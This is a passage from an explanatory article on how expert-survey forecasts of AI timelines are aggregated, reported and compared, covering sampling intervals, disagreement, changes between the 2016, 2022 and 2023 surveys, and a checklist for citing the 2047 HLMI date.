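2. Combine the curves of the people drawn.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times.
4. For each year, sort the 10,000 combined probabilities and keep the middle 95%.

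The analyst can also record the date when each of the 10,000 curves reaches 50%, which gives an interval for the forecast date. Grace et al. and Zhang et al. both drew whole respondents instead of single answers. One person's three answers depend on each other, and treating them as answers from three people would usually make the interval too narrow.

The interval narrows as the sample grows, because unusually early and late respondents are more likely to balance out. Its width is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of respondents, so halving it takes four times as many people. Disagreement among respondents doesn't generally shrink as the sample grows. The next table assumes that people's probabilities for some year average 50%, with a standard deviation of 35 percentage points.

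| Respondents | 95% interval for the average | Middle half of respondents |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 43% to 57% | 15% to 85% |
| 400 | 47% to 53% | 15% to 85% |
| 1,600 | 48% to 52% | 15% to 85% |

The HLMI date was based on answers from 461 people in 2022 and 1,714 in 2023, an increase that should have cut the width of the interval almost in half. Grace and colleagues point out that the interval narrowed because the sample was larger, not because respondents' predictions converged.

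The 2.4-point limit in the first table comes from the same arithmetic. Probabilities that average 50% have their largest standard deviation, 50 points, when half are 0% and half are 100%. Dividing 50 by the square root of 1,714, the number of HLMI respondents, gives a standard error of 1.2 points, and a 95% interval extends about twice that in each direction. An error of 2.4 points would move the HLMI date by a few years. For FAOL, with 774 respondents, the limit is 3.5 points. The FAOL curve rises by half a point a year or less around its 50% date, so a 3.5-point error would move the date by seven years or more.

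A bootstrap interval covers only the uncertainty from which researchers happened to be sampled. It would be just as narrow if every respondent had misread the question, and it leaves out the 17-year gap between the two framings.

Readers often mistake a narrow interval for agreement or predictability. *An illusion of predictability in scientific results* found that even experts confuse the precision of an estimate with the variability of individual outcomes. In the experiments in *How visualizing inferential uncertainty can mislead readers about treatment effects* (2020), people who saw 95% confidence intervals overestimated a treatment's effect, compared with people who saw intervals for individual outcomes. Neither study was about AI forecasts, but a narrow band around an HLMI curve can lead readers to make the same mistake.

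### Showing how much respondents disagree

Earlier ESPAI charts illustrated disagreement by drawing the curves of a few dozen randomly chosen respondents. Adamczewski replaces these with a shaded area covering the middle half of respondents' curves at each year. A band containing 95% of the curves would fill almost the whole chart.

For the merged question about all tasks or occupations, the middle half of respondents put the chance of automation by 2048 between 1% and 60%. For 2103, the middle half ranged from 25% to 100%. These figures come from the fitted curves, since nobody answered a question about 2048 or 2103.

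Some of that range comes from wording, because the merged sample contains four groups who answered different questions. But people also disagree widely when they answer the same question. When the organisers asked the fixed-years group how likely it was that machines could do a retail salesperson's job by 2043, the middle half of the answers ranged from 30% to 90%.

Researchers may not realise how much their forecasts differ. In the 2023 survey, 671 people estimated how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI will arrive. Grace and colleagues report that 44% chose "not much", 46% "a moderate amount" and only 10% "a lot". This is only weak evidence, because people may mean different things by "a lot".

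### One date or two points on the curve

Adamczewski recommends reporting two points on the combined curve instead of a single 50% year. Adamczewski's short version for the merged question is that experts think automation is unlikely (20%) by 2048 but will probably be feasible (80%) by 2103. Adamczewski thinks rounding these years to 2050 and 2100 loses nothing of value.

The main argument for reporting two points is that readers easily mistake a single year for a prediction of when the event will happen. They also can't infer the shape of the curve from the 50% year alone. The published HLMI curve takes 16 years to rise from 20% to 50% and another 63 to reach 80%, so a reader who knows only "2047" might picture a much narrower range, centred on that year.

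Leaving out the 50% year has drawbacks, though. That year depends least on the combining rule, while the 20% and 80% years depend heavily on how much weight the rule gives to minority views. Under the ESPAI rule, the 20% and 80% years for FAOL are almost 800 years apart, a range too wide for most readers to use. Readers also need a 50% year to compare the result with older surveys, which reported one.

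Two points on the combined curve don't show how much researchers disagree, so Adamczewski's longer description adds the range covering the middle half of their estimates for each point. The shortest suggested version, that full automation is most likely to become feasible between 2048 and 2103, omits both the ranges and the probabilities. A reader could take that range of years as near-certain, although 40% of the probability lies outside it, half of that before 2048.

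Reporting three points avoids most of these problems. The Forecasting Research Institute did this for AGI, giving the years by which the forecast probability of AGI reached 25%, 50% and 75%. A summary of ESPAI could give the 20%, 50% and 80% years in one sentence, and a second sentence could give the range covering the middle half of respondents' estimates for one of those years.

### When the method or the question changes

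The forecast date can change between surveys even if no researcher has changed their mind, for example because the surveys combined the estimates differently. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by recalculating the 2016 survey's HLMI date with their own combining rule, which changed it from 2061 to 2058. They then compared it with the date from their 2019 survey, which was 2060.

Even that comparison involves two different questions, because the main sample in 2019 forecast an easier target than the 2016 respondents did. The forecast date moved two years later, from 2058 to 2060. If the easier target led respondents to give even slightly earlier dates, the date for the original target would have moved by more than two years. Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference between the two surveys, but the change in definition could have offset a change in opinion, and a test can't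 separate the two.

When a question's wording changes between surveys, the results can still support a conclusion if the forecasts move in the opposite direction from the wording's effect. The 2019 milestone questions asked about public achievement instead of feasibility, which could only have made the dates later. The forecasts still moved earlier for 13 of 18 milestones, including by 24.7 years for a *New York Times* bestseller, so the new wording can't explain those changes.

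Writers also introduce errors when they copy dates from one paper to another. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a report on expert forecasts about digital minds, lists HLMI dates of 2061, 2050 and 2047 from the three ESPAI surveys and describes a 13-year shift in two years. The date from the 2022 survey should be 2060, since 2050 would make the last shift only three years. The last two surveys were also little more than a year apart, not two. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* compares the FAOL date with an HLMI date but quotes Müller and Bostrom's older, easier definition of HLMI. A reader would conclude that the 69-year gap is between an easy target and a hard one, but the 2023 definition of HLMI covered every task.

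Waiting times can also mislead. Someone who always expects HLMI in 2061 would answer "45 years" in 2016 and "39 years" in 2022. The wait is shorter only because time has passed, so calendar dates better show whether beliefs have changed.

### The panel whose answers moved both ways

Zhang and colleagues recontacted a panel of 49 people. The panel's aggregate date moved from 2062 to 2076, even though the median wait for a 50% chance fell from 47 years to 40 among the 27 people in the fixed-probabilities framing.

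Both results can hold because the aggregate also includes the other 22 people, who became much more sceptical.

| Chance of HLMI within | Median, 2016 | Median, 2019 | Mean, 2016 | Mean, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 2% | 1% | 9% | 5% |
| 20 years | 10% | 4% | 21% | 11% |
| 40 years | 22% | 10% | 42% | 25% |

These probabilities should have risen slightly if opinions had stayed the same, since 40 years from the survey meant 2056 the first time and 2059 the second. Instead they roughly halved, and a fall of that size can make the date when a fitted curve reaches 50% much later. A gamma curve with a shape of 1 reaches 50% after 112 years if it passes through 22% at 40 years, and after 263 years if it passes through 10% at 40 years.

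The seven-year fall in the other group also means less than it seems. About three of those years passed between the surveys, and the group's median waits for a 10% and a 90% chance each grew by three years. The aggregate uses curves fitted to all three answers, so an earlier 50% answer doesn't guarantee that the curve moves earlier.

Zhang and colleagues used randomisation tests to estimate how often an aggregate shift at least this large would arise by chance if the survey year had no effect. It would happen about one time in ten (p = 0.10 or 0.11, depending on how they measured the distance between the curves), so the shift was not statistically significant.

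When they tested the raw answers in each framing separately, only the fixed-years group showed a marked change (p = 0.026). That just misses the 0.025 threshold set by a standard correction for running two tests. The panel is therefore weak evidence that some researchers became more sceptical, but with only 49 people, the lack of a significant result doesn't show that opinion was stable.

### The shift between 2022 and 2023

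The largest changes in any ESPAI comparison came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when the 50% date moved 13 years earlier for HLMI and 48 years earlier for FAOL. Grace and colleagues list the dates for all three surveys in their preprint.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of HLMI | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 10% chance of FAOL | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
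| 50% chance of FAOL | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

(The journal article gives 2136 for the 2016 FAOL date, probably because the abstract of the original paper rounds 122 years to 120.)

The organisers kept the same HLMI and FAOL questions and the same two framings, and again fitted gamma curves and took the mean of the probabilities. The 2022 date in the table also includes the later corrections to the code and data cleaning. Differences in method are therefore unlikely to explain the shift.

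Grace and colleagues tested the shift only among respondents in the fixed-probabilities framing. They used Yuen's test, which compares averages after dropping a share of the highest and lowest answers, so a few enormous answers can't determine the result.

| Fall in the wait for a 50% chance | Difference in trimmed means | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 12.5 years | 7.6 to 17.4 | 0.0001 |
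| FAOL | 37.5 years | 13.1 to 62.0 | 0.0052 |

The time between the surveys accounts for a little over a year of each fall, but even the low end of the HLMI interval is well above that. The HLMI result also remains significant after correcting for all 39 tests of this kind in the preprint's appendix. The FAOL result does not, though an analyst who had chosen HLMI and FAOL beforehand would need to correct for only two tests.

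The size of the FAOL shift is much less certain than its direction. The interval for the shift runs from 13 to 62 years, and the 2022 date came from just 202 people. That date was also unusually late, so the forecast moved 48 years earlier compared with the 2022 survey but only 22 years earlier compared with the 2016 survey.

The main change was that the organisers widened the sample from two venues to six. Authors at the two original venues gave similar answers, which is evidence against the wider pool being the main cause.

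The respondents' backgrounds could have changed too, but this can't explain much of the shift. In the largest difference Grace and colleagues report, people who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else. Even if nobody in the 2022 sample and everybody in the 2023 sample had taken their first degree in Asia, that would account for only about 11 of the 13 years. A realistic change in the mix would account for one or two years.

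Surveying the same people again would show more directly whether opinions have changed. In mid-2025 and again nine months later, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the same 264 experts and superforecasters to rate AI's likely impact by 2040. The experts' average rating rose by 0.20 on a scale that goes up to 10, and no new respondents joined who could have caused the rise.

The HLMI date probably moved earlier because researchers' expectations changed, but the change was uneven. The 10% date moved only two years earlier between 2022 and 2023, and it was still two years later than in 2016. The dates for the 32 nearer-term tasks in both surveys moved earlier by an average of one year, but 11 of them moved later. The claim that timelines shortened by 13 years is therefore true only of the 50% date for HLMI.

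### A checklist for a published date

The table lists eight things to check before relying on a date, with the answers for 2047.

| Check | Question to ask | The 2047 date |
|---|---|---|
| Event | What has to happen, and under what assumptions? | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, whether or not anyone uses them. Assumes no major disruption to science. |
| Framing | Did respondents give years, probabilities or both? | Half gave each. The separate dates are 2040 and 2057. |
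| "Never" | Could people give this answer, and how did analysts count it? | People could type it only in the fixed-probabilities framing. Analysts entered 100 million years, and the exact number made little difference. |
| Curve | What did analysts fit, and does it matter? | Gamma curves, by least squares. Other curves give almost the same combined result. |
| Combining rule | Is the date a mean or a median, and of what? | Mean of probabilities. The median of curves gives a similar 50% date but later early dates. |
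| Weights | How much does each group or question count? | Equal weight for the two framings. FAOL answers are not included. |
| Spread | Does the range show uncertainty, disagreement or sampling error? | The paper's shaded band shows sampling error. A sample of individual curves gives a rough idea of disagreement. |
| Data and code | Can someone else repeat the analysis? | Yes. The cleaned, anonymous responses and Adamczewski's code are public. |

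The 2047 date does well on the curve, the data and the code. Its main weaknesses are the framing, which moves it by 7 to 10 years, and the choice of event, since a similar question about occupations gives a date of 2116.

Someone citing the survey could give its most important points in two sentences: "In October 2023, the average forecast of 1,714 AI researchers put the chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people at 20% by 2031, 50% by 2047 and 80% by 2110, assuming no major disruption to science. A smaller group in the same survey, asked about occupations instead of tasks, gave a 50% chance by 2116."
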